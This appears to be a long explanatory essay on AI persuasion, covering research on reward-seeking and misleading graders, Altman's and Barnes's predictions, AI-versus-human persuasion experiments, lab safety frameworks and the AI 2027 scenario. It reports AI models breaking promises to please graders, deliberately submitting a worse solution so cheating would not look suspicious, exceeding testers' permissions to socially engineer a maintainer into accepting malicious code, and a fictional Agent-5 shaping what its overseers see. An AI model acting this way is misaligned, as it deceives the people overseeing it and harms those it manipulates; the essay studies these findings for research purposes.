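Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the language model no longer gained reward at the expense of correct answers. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgements, so they haven't shown that the effect Wen and colleagues found would disappear in every case. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but argue that we can't tell from Wen and colleagues' experiment how often ordinary training does so.

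Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information by design, since real judges don't know everything either. They have a point, because when a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise one, training can only reward sounding right. This describes a 2024 reading test poorly, but it fits AI 2027 better, because people there have to grade research they barely understand. Even under these conditions, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy isn't guaranteed. It didn't return when Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept the newer model, which learned very little.

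Newer work gives better evidence that training makes models take their graders into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

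A version from late in the training run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training, although the trend was less clear on some other tasks. In a separate model trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards whatever the grader rewarded was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

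This shows a growing willingness to please the grader, which is different from skill at persuading people. The model only has to identify what the grader rewards and do it, without changing the grader's mind, and in coding tasks the grader is often a program. Højmark and colleagues cite one example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that is closer to a social skill. A model that had obtained the correct answers without permission submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It took into account how a person might react, much as Agent-5 does when it decides what the Oversight Committee should see.

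Researchers could test the accidental route directly by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could take versions of a model from early and late in a training run like o3's, have each talk to thousands of volunteers, and see whether the later versions changed more minds.

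## What did Sam Altman predict, and does AI 2027 contradict him?

In October 2023, a year and a half before AI 2027 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* is time-stamped 1:19 a.m. on 25 October, which was the afternoon of the 24th in California if the stamp is in British time.

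The prediction is a single sentence, and Altman didn't say whom the AI would have to out-persuade. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, asked several commentators about it for Fox News the following week, and they seem to have applied different standards. Phil Siegel, who runs a centre for disaster simulations, thought some AI was already superhumanly persuasive, because it could convince people that a wrong answer was right. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of a conservative political group, said such an AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human, so there was "nothing superhuman about it".

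"Well before" could mean months or decades, though presumably long enough for the strange outcomes to happen. Lee notes that Altman didn't explain what those outcomes might be. "Superhuman at general intelligence" could mean either artificial superintelligence (ASI) or an AI that is only somewhat better than people at most things. Altman gave no reasons for expecting this order.

### Persuasion by accident

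Altman came back to the subject in October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen asked about chatbots that encourage people's delusions. Altman called this a very small but real problem and said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT because of it, but he was more worried about something else.

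Altman thinks most people who think about AI safety fear either a bad person using AI to do harm or an AI that deliberately takes over. He finds it scarier that AI models could "accidentally take over the world", a possibility he thinks people rarely discuss. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, the model might subtly convince everyone of something without anybody intending it.

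This would take much less skill than the 2023 post suggests. Suppose a model moved each of its users by half a point on a 100-point scale. A human canvasser who moved people that little would be ineffective, but a model that did the same to hundreds of millions of people, all in the same direction, could decide close elections. Altman said in the interview that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. The accidental persuader he described could therefore rival the best human organisations at mass influence without being as persuasive as a good salesman in any one conversation. He gave no date, so we can't treat the remark as an update to his earlier prediction.

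Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Cowen's experience is a better objection to the 2023 post than to accidental persuasion, because students know when a professor is trying to change their minds and can resist. A stronger objection to accidental persuasion is that people use models from several companies, and those models might drift in different directions.

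Some of Altman's other remarks in the interview fit AI 2027's order better than his own. He expected an AI to make good decisions for a company before people got comfortable with an AI in charge, because people trust other people much more than they trust AI, even when that is irrational. He also doubted that GPT-6 would have the intangible knowledge of countries like Saudi Arabia that OpenAI gets from human experts, and a negotiator needs a lot of that knowledge. But he didn't think a chief executive's public role was beyond AI. He said that if he could pretend to be a politician, an AI could too.

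### Short conversations and long plans

Altman's post doesn't give reasons for his prediction, but Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) does. Barnes, who later founded METR, wrote it when GPT-3 was new and drew heavily on researcher Carl Shulman's ideas. She asks whether dangerous persuasion could arrive well before artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Part of Barnes's case is that language models are naturally suited to persuasion, because they learn from human writing and quickly pick up how a particular group talks and how to sound wise. She guessed that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faking empathy and group membership. If so, a model could become very persuasive while it was still bad at careful reasoning.

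In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which suggests that she was wrong about the method. But this doesn't weaken her conclusion much. Chatbots knew an enormous number of facts long before they could run a company, so persuasion through information could also come early.

Barnes's best argument is that persuasion requires less long-term planning than running a company. An AI that runs a company has to carry out plans that take months, and it may not discover a mistake until long after making it. A persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours. Even if developers rewarded the AI for what its listener believed several days later, she argues, training it would be much easier than training an AI to act in the world for months or years. The AI could start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and it could judge how well it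 was doing from the listener's tone. She therefore thinks persuasive AI could plausibly start to shape society several years before AGI.

One objection is that the most valuable persuasion takes longer, since a president doesn't hand over his China policy after one good chat. Barnes answers that in each conversation, the AI only has to persuade people to trust it more than other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. Many short successes could then add up to a long relationship. This would probably work better on a lonely user than on a senator, who hears from rival advisers between conversations.

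### Thirty million chats

Conversations can also supply a great deal of training data. Barnes calculates that if a developer paid people $20 an hour to talk to an AI and then report their opinions, $100 million would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as the British levers study used to train its reward model, and that study got a measurable improvement. Advertisers can collect still more data by showing people different versions of an advertisement and comparing the results.

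This feedback measures what people say immediately afterwards, when they may just be polite or may have changed their minds only briefly. An AI trained on the 30 million chats might therefore become very good at winning short-lived agreement. Barnes also distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. She suspects that professed beliefs are easier to change but matter less. A developer could run follow-up surveys or watch what people do later, but this is slower and gives less data.

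Persuasion also doesn't require a laboratory or robots. A new drug has to go through trials, and a robot economy has to build factories, but an AI can persuade people through a chat window. This is a good reason to expect AI to change politics before manufacturing, but a weaker reason to expect superhuman persuasion before ASI, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define ASI by cognitive tasks, so it doesn't need robots either. Persuasion also has a physical bottleneck, since it depends on a human listener.

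### Trust is slow

Barnes takes the case against early persuasion seriously. Our ancestors lived among people who wanted to manipulate them, so evolution has probably removed the easiest ways for a stranger to control us. The CIA looked for such methods in its MKUltra programme and didn't find much, although Barnes has the impression that the research was poor. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If a short message could reliably change someone's politics, she would expect more people to switch.

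On her account, persuaders lack time with each person. Friends and partners probably influence our views much more than advertisements do, but a campaign can't give every voter a charming new friend. AI could, so an AI with only ordinary human charm might have a very large effect if people spent enough time with it.

This makes AI influence more likely but also slower, because companies would have to build the companions and assistants, people would have to adopt them, and the relationships would have to develop. Barnes expects this to take several years, so she thinks it matters only if AI progress is relatively slow. AI 2027's timeline is too short for that, but Agent-5 needs only a small audience of senior officials, who can then make decisions for everyone else.

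A company that has earned people's trust also has a reason not to use that trust to persuade them. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that if ChatGPT took money to recommend a worse hotel over a better one, the effect on its relationship with users would probably be "catastrophic". His reasoning would also apply if users found out that ChatGPT was promoting politicians. But they might not find out, and a government that controlled an AI might not care about losing customers.

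### Who would pay for it

There is enough money to develop persuasive AI early. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and Barnes guesses that governments and others spend tens of billions a year on propaganda. A small fraction of either would pay for a major research project. She also expects the entertainment industry to develop realistic, attractive avatars for its own purposes, and these could then be used for persuasion.

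But a rich industry doesn't always build the AI it could use. Barnes points out that an AI company, DeepMind, created AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, even though the pharmaceutical industry is very large. If only a few companies can build the best AI, their priorities matter more than the advertisers' budgets. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's priority is AI research.

Altman's stated priorities are closer to OpenBrain's than to an advertiser's. In the interview, he said he wanted OpenAI to discover new science and make money from it. He expected the company to try advertising at some point but didn't think it was the biggest opportunity. If OpenAI follows that plan, it won't put much deliberate effort into persuasion, so the early persuader Altman predicted would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps as a by-product of making a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people like.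 Barnes warned in 2021 that training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Such a model would keep its users but wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

### Barnes's odds

Barnes estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning. Her estimates assume that somebody spends about $100 million developing each kind, on top of general progress in AI.

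| Kind of AI | What it has to achieve with about half of people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know it may lie and show them fake evidence, but after talking to it they trust it over other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
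| Assistant | It is so reliable on everyday matters that they prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers". Even so, the person who set out the most detailed arguments for early persuasion thought each kind would probably not arrive that early.

Barnes's estimates don't translate directly into odds for Altman's prediction. His deadline is easier to meet than hers, because an AI could plan strategically over months and still be far short of ASI. Persuasion could therefore arrive too late for her prediction but in time for his. However, none of her tests requires the AI to beat the best human persuader. An AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic human partner would pass, and many people already have such partners. If Altman meant better than the best human, his prediction is harder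 to satisfy in this respect.

### A month at 250 times normal speed

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 becomes superhuman at office politics in November 2027, and ASI arrives in December. If Altman meant ASI, the scenario matches his prediction that superhuman persuasion comes first, but a one-month gap is too short to count as "well before".

The month looks much longer if we measure it in research, using the AI R&D progress multiplier. In June 2027 of the story, the multiplier is 10, which the AI Futures Project describes as about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the milestone Agent-5 reaches in November, and at 2,000 for ASI. A month is a twelfth of a year, so:

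- at a multiplier of 250, one month contains 250 ÷ 12, or about 21 years of human-only progress;
- at a multiplier of 2,000, one month contains 2,000 ÷ 12, or about 167 years.

The multiplier climbs from 250 to 2,000 during the month, so the true figure lies between what those two rates would give, at the roughly 50 years calculated earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for this step give the same result, since 95 years of human work in 0.16 years is an average speed-up of about 590, or 50 years of progress a month.

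These are years of work by a large, modern AI company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, not by the handful of laboratories that worked on AI in the 1960s. But the conversion counts only progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project says that about half of normal AI progress used to come from algorithms and half from more computing power, and the AIs don't speed up the supply of chips nearly as much as they speed up algorithms. If chips keep arriving at the normal rate, the month contains about 25 years of ordinary AI progress rather than 50.

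The multiplier also becomes hard to interpret at these speeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AIs would eventually make discoveries that humans could never make alone. The multiplier for those discoveries would be infinite, and the two admit they aren't sure how to handle this.

Still, the conversion shows that the disagreement with Altman is mostly about how much AI will speed up AI research, which he doesn't mention in his post. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will become a superhuman persuader when it is 50 years of human research short of ASI. One expects AI to be speeding up research by a factor of about 600 by then, and the other expects a factor of 10. The first will predict a gap of one month, and the second a gap of five years. A third forecaster who expected no speed-up would predict a gap of 50 years. All three expect AI to gain the skills in the same order, but only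 the second and third could agree with Altman's post.

AI 2027 does contradict Altman if we measure in calendar time, which is the better measure for a prediction about how AI will affect society. The strange outcomes he described would happen to people, who live by the calendar. Congress can't fit 50 years of adapting between November and December, however much OpenBrain's algorithms have improved. Agent-5 does get extra time, but this helps it and not the people it is persuading. At 200 times human thinking speed, the average the AI Futures Project assumes for the first half of 2028, each copy can fit almost 17 years of thought into a month.

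Even the agreement about order depends on "superhuman at general intelligence" meaning ASI. If it means better than top human experts in most fields, AI 2027 puts persuasion and general intelligence at about the same time. In November, Agent-5 can already teach itself to exceed top experts outside AI research. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 reaches both levels in the same month, February 2028.

AI 2027 also has AI surpass humans at coding and AI research before persuasion. This doesn't conflict with Altman's post, because he compared persuasion only with general intelligence. His prediction could still be right if AI mastered coding and AI research first, as long as other abilities took much longer.

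If the events in AI 2027 unfolded more slowly, their dates would be closer to Altman's prediction, though not by much at the speeds its authors consider likely. Lifland's median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to ASI is two years, compared with nine months in the story. If every step lengthened by the same proportion, the one-month gap would become a little under three months.

### Friends and advisers by summer

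The gap is wider for weaker kinds of persuasion, which appear in the scenario well before November. Agent-3 starts to resemble Barnes's assistant in June 2027, when it begins to win over OpenBrain's sceptical staff with its good record on short-term decisions. Barnes expected an assistant to gain influence in this way, as people who found its answers reliable where they could check them came to trust it where they couldn't.

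The companion Barnes describes partly exists by July in AI 2027, when 10 per cent of Americans consider an AI a close friend. That is well below the half of users her test requires, but the 10 per cent is a share of all Americans, including those who have never tried to befriend an AI. AI 2027 doesn't specify how much these friends change people's opinions. Agent-3-mini may also become more persuasive than the ordinary person in July.

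If Altman had one of these lower bars in mind, AI 2027 leaves five or six months between persuasion and ASI. That is still a short time for a society to experience very strange outcomes, but it is more than half the time the story takes to get from superhuman coding to ASI. The story is also consistent with AIs passing the lower bars before 2027 begins.

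## Are AI systems already more persuasive than people, and how far could they go?

In short text conversations with strangers, current AI models change more minds than any people researchers have compared them with, including world-champion debaters. They have therefore passed the first of the four bars for "superhuman", persuading better than an ordinary person. In this one setting, they have probably also passed the second, persuading better than the best individual. Nobody has tested whether an AI can pass the third, beating the best organisations at mass influence. No AI is close to the fourth, being able to convince anyone of anything.

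### Champions and canvassers

The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. The team didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

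The team recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. It held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. It recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. It also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

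| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

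The AIs moved listeners by about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments are combined. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

During the coaching, debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

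The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AIs wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AIs did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So the AIs' lead probably comes from saying more rather than from choosing better words.

I don't think this disqualifies the result, since a chess computer also wins partly by calculating faster. Even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best-prepared arguers in the world. But the experiment may have put people at a bigger disadvantage than they have in ordinary life. The chat software stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply, and it blocked pasting, so a canvasser couldn't use paragraphs written in advance.

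In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per listener and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence. This is a large difference in real behaviour, but it is easier for people to give away part of a bonus they have just received than to commit to a monthly direct debit.

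Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the team surveyed the listeners again, in most cases about ten months after their policy conversations. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. An adviser who talks to the same official every day could presumably keep renewing the effect, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

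### A draw on average until 2025

AI performed much less impressively in older studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

That average combines very different tests. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message rather than a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, format and topic together explained about 82 per cent of the variation between studies. With only twelve comparisons, three factors can fit the data well by chance, and none was statistically significant by itself. Still, the later results fit the idea that newer models in live conversation are more persuasive.

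One of the seven studies, first published as *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2024), had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents were given personal information about the people they were debating. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.7 per cent, compared with a human opponent. If the chance of this was 50 per cent with a human opponent, it would be about 65 per cent with GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the information.

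This study is one reason people expected personalisation to be AI's great advantage. But it had only 150 debates per condition, and the plausible range for the 81.7 per cent figure runs from 26 to 161 per cent. The levers study, in which personal data added less than a point, was far larger and is much better evidence. The earlier study still shows that GPT-4 could already match ordinary people in a debate.

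### Paid to mislead

Ordinary volunteers may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants based on their performance in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. The others earned money for steering a quiz taker, over chat, towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with another group of quiz takers and tried to steer them in the same way.

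Quiz takers followed Claude on 67.5 per cent of questions and the human persuaders on 59.9 per cent. The difference was largest when the persuader was lying:

| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers who followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Right answers after honest advice (70.2% when working alone) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
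| Right answers after misleading advice (70.2% when working alone) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the AI was better than people at misleading quiz takers but not significantly better overall. So even among models from 2024, whether AI was more persuasive than a motivated amateur depended on the model.

Claude's advantage also wore off. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, so its lead was only about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance with it fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Those who caught out a human persuader in the same way hardly changed their behaviour. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI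 once they had seen it was unreliable. This is a problem for any AI that deceives people it must keep talking to, unless it is good enough not to get caught.

### Voters who have already chosen

In an election, many voters have a side before the conversation starts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on persuading voters, covering the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the three national elections, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

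Three to five rounds of conversation shifted preferences more than a video advertisement typically does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads.

Political advertisements barely move anyone, so that is less dramatic than it sounds. The experiments also didn't include human canvassers, so they don't show whether an AI is better than a person at winning votes. And the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more suspicious than ordinary voters, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

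### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI tried to measure persuasion well before most of these studies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first plan for handling dangerous abilities, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. It set four levels, based on what kind of human persuasion a model could produce at almost no cost:

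| Level | The model is as persuasive as |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | "A country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI said it would not release a model still rated High after safety measures, or continue developing one still rated Critical.

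OpenAI's Medium level is close to the ordinary-person bar, and its Critical level, the only one it called "superhuman", is close to convincing anyone of anything. The gap between them is large, because a model could out-argue every champion debater and still fall far short of a person who can change a whole country's politics. The models of 2026 seem to be in that gap.

OpenAI's main test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models reply to old posts, then asked human raters to score the AI replies and real human replies from 1 to 5. A model's "percentile" is the chance that a random reply from it scores higher than a random human reply. GPT-3.5 was at the 38th percentile, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*. By December 2024, GPT-4o and o1 were between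 the 80th and 90th, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which puts "clear superhuman performance" above the 95th.

That threshold is higher than it looks. If human and AI scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, an AI wins 95 per cent of random match-ups only when its average reply is about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average human reply, which puts it above 99 per cent of human replies. At the 85th percentile, where the AI wins 85 per cent of match-ups, its average reply would beat about 93 per cent of human replies.

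A more basic weakness of the test is that raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed anyone's mind. The people who wrote the original posts never saw the AI's replies. The test also compared those replies with random Reddit comments, which are easy to beat.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave that model the same range of scores and the same overall rating, Medium, because it didn't outperform top human writers. It also reports games in which one AI tries to manipulate another. In one, a model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which has been given an imaginary $100. Without safety measures, o3-mini got a payment 79 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the money. In another, the model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret word without becoming suspicious. More intelligent models seemed to be better at this, which mildly supports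 the idea that persuasiveness comes with general ability, although the game tested persuasion of a model rather than a person.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking it

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories on 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

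OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also says many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Instead of setting a threshold, it prohibits using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates people who use them for influence operations.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, finds only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. The reviewer concedes this is partly fair, because society can cope with some harms after they begin. But the reviewer thinks a company should track risks long before they become problems, and worries that OpenAI's approach will delay that work until it is too late.

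I think the objection is stronger for AI 2027's kind of persuasion than for ordinary disinformation. Journalists can correct a false rumour, but officials who take an AI's advice and give it more autonomy may be unable to take that autonomy back.

OpenAI's new framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Much like AI 2027, it therefore has thresholds for research ability but not for persuasion.

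Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still had one. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among four areas where severe harm is most likely. Its experiments, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), cover public policy, finance and health in America, Britain and India. They separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work, and they track participants' actions as well as their beliefs.

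The UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments with debaters and canvassers, has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

### Seventy-three people out of 8,000

No experiment has tested the third bar, which compares an AI with a political party or an intelligence agency at mass influence. The indirect evidence suggests that current AIs would struggle to meet it, mainly because people have to be willing to talk to them.

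Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to a news feature in *Science* summarised in Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). If an AI moved each of those 73 by 13 points, the average opinion across all 8,000 would move by about 0.12 points. An advertisement has a tiny effect on each viewer, but it can reach people who would not agree to a 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that across digital media, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

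Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence service can buy superhuman persuasion, we should see it working in the real world, and he finds no evidence that it is. He thinks this matters beyond politics because persuasion is one of the few tasks without easily checkable answers where we can compare test results with real-world results. AI companies can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers. If models' skill at persuasion in tests doesn't carry over to the real world, their skill at research might not either.

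This is a reasonable worry, but the lack of evidence is less informative than it seems. Intelligence services don't publish their results, and a campaign that wins with AI's help can't easily show that the AI was responsible. Campaigns have also had little time to use models this good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

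An AI has also tried to persuade someone who had not signed up for an experiment. According to AISI, in the summer of 2026 a model working on a cybersecurity exercise went beyond what its testers had allowed. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch agrees with Tadepalli that AIs probably don't beat professionals in the real world. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than the experiments do, including building relationships, shaping what large groups take for granted and inventing ideologies. Linch's examples of peak human ability are Henry Kissinger at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions and Donald Trump on television. In *Why I worry about superhuman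 AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch still places AI "well within the human range", but thinks it reasonably likely to exceed the human peak in the near future.

This is consistent with the debating results, because champion debaters aren't the best humans at most of the things on Linch's list. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts. They also tested only text. Agent-5 wins over officials by video, over months, on questions that matter enormously to them, and no experiment has come close to those conditions.

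### Clinton, Bolt and the speed of light

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the best humans were already about as persuasive as anyone can be. If they aren't, an AI that matched them at everything on Linch's list could still have room to improve.

Alexander's argument relies on the shape of a bell curve. Most people aren't very charismatic, a few are, and somebody like Clinton stands out at the far end, as Usain Bolt does among runners. Alexander puts both at about six standard deviations above average, a level that roughly one person in a billion reaches. If the laws of nature limited running to 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would be bunched together at that speed and nobody would stand out. Since Bolt does stand out, the size of the population must determine how fast the fastest person is, and a larger population would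 probably have produced someone faster. By the same reasoning, Clinton is just the most charismatic of a few billion people, and there is no reason for the true limit of charisma to be at his level.

The comparison with running is weaker than it looks. Alexander notes that the speed of light is about ten million times Bolt's top speed, but nothing with legs comes near it, and a cheetah runs only two or three times as fast as Bolt. More importantly, a runner doesn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas persuasion is limited partly by the listener, who stays the same however clever the speaker becomes.

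Charisma also has no natural unit. We can rank people by charm, but we can turn any ranking into a bell curve by choosing the scale, as IQ test designers do. So the fact that Clinton stands out doesn't show how far he is from the limit.

The debating experiments offer a better test because they put human persuaders on a common scale, and there the best humans do score close together. Ordinary workers averaged 4.7 points, tournament winners 7.2, elite debaters 8.3 and coached debaters 9.7, with nobody estimated above 9.9. The team detected no differences among the elite debaters, partly because each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to reveal small differences. Even so, by Alexander's reasoning, this pattern should make us suspect a limit just above the best human.

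There was such a limit, but it came from how fast people can think and type. The AIs exceeded it, reaching 13.9 points, and fell back to the debaters' level when the team slowed them down. Alexander's conclusion was right in this case, even though the evidence he asks us to look for would have pointed the other way. The result also suggests that AI could surpass the best people wherever the thing that limits them doesn't limit a machine. Lack of time with each listener is another plausible example, but a limit on how far the listener can be persuaded would apply to both people and AIs.

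We can also compare these results with AI 2027's standard for ASI, which is a lead over the best professional twice as large as the gap between the best and the median. If we take the canvassers' average of 6.9 points as the median and 9.9 as the best, the best is 1.43 times as persuasive as the median. Multiplying 9.9 by 1.43 twice gives about 20 points. The AIs are at 13.9, or 1.4 times the best human, so they have covered roughly half the required distance on a logarithmic scale. Twenty points fits easily on a 100-point scale, unlike the 54 in the earlier invented example. This calculation is rough because 19 canvassers don't represent the profession and the estimate for the best debater is uncertain, and it applies only to this kind of persuasion.

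### How well do people resist?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is probably the best-known sceptic about mass persuasion. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are not gullible. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider how far to trust the source, and most propaganda and advertising fails to persuade people who weren't already inclined to agree.

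The quiz experiment fits this well, since most people resisted Claude when it argued for a wrong answer and trusted it less once they had seen through it. The debating experiments fit badly, because listeners could hardly detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changing minds as accurate ones.

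The likely explanation is that quiz takers could check what they were told and had reason to. They often knew the answer already, they had money at stake, and the organisers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful. The AIs discussing British policy averaged 37 claims in 14 minutes, and a listener can't check more than a few of those. Prior knowledge helped a little. The AIs' lead over people was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

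So people probably resist persuasion best on matters they understand and can verify, and worst on technical questions where they depend on the speaker. This is a concern for AI 2027's Oversight Committee, which has to judge whether an AI is safe using evidence the AI provides.

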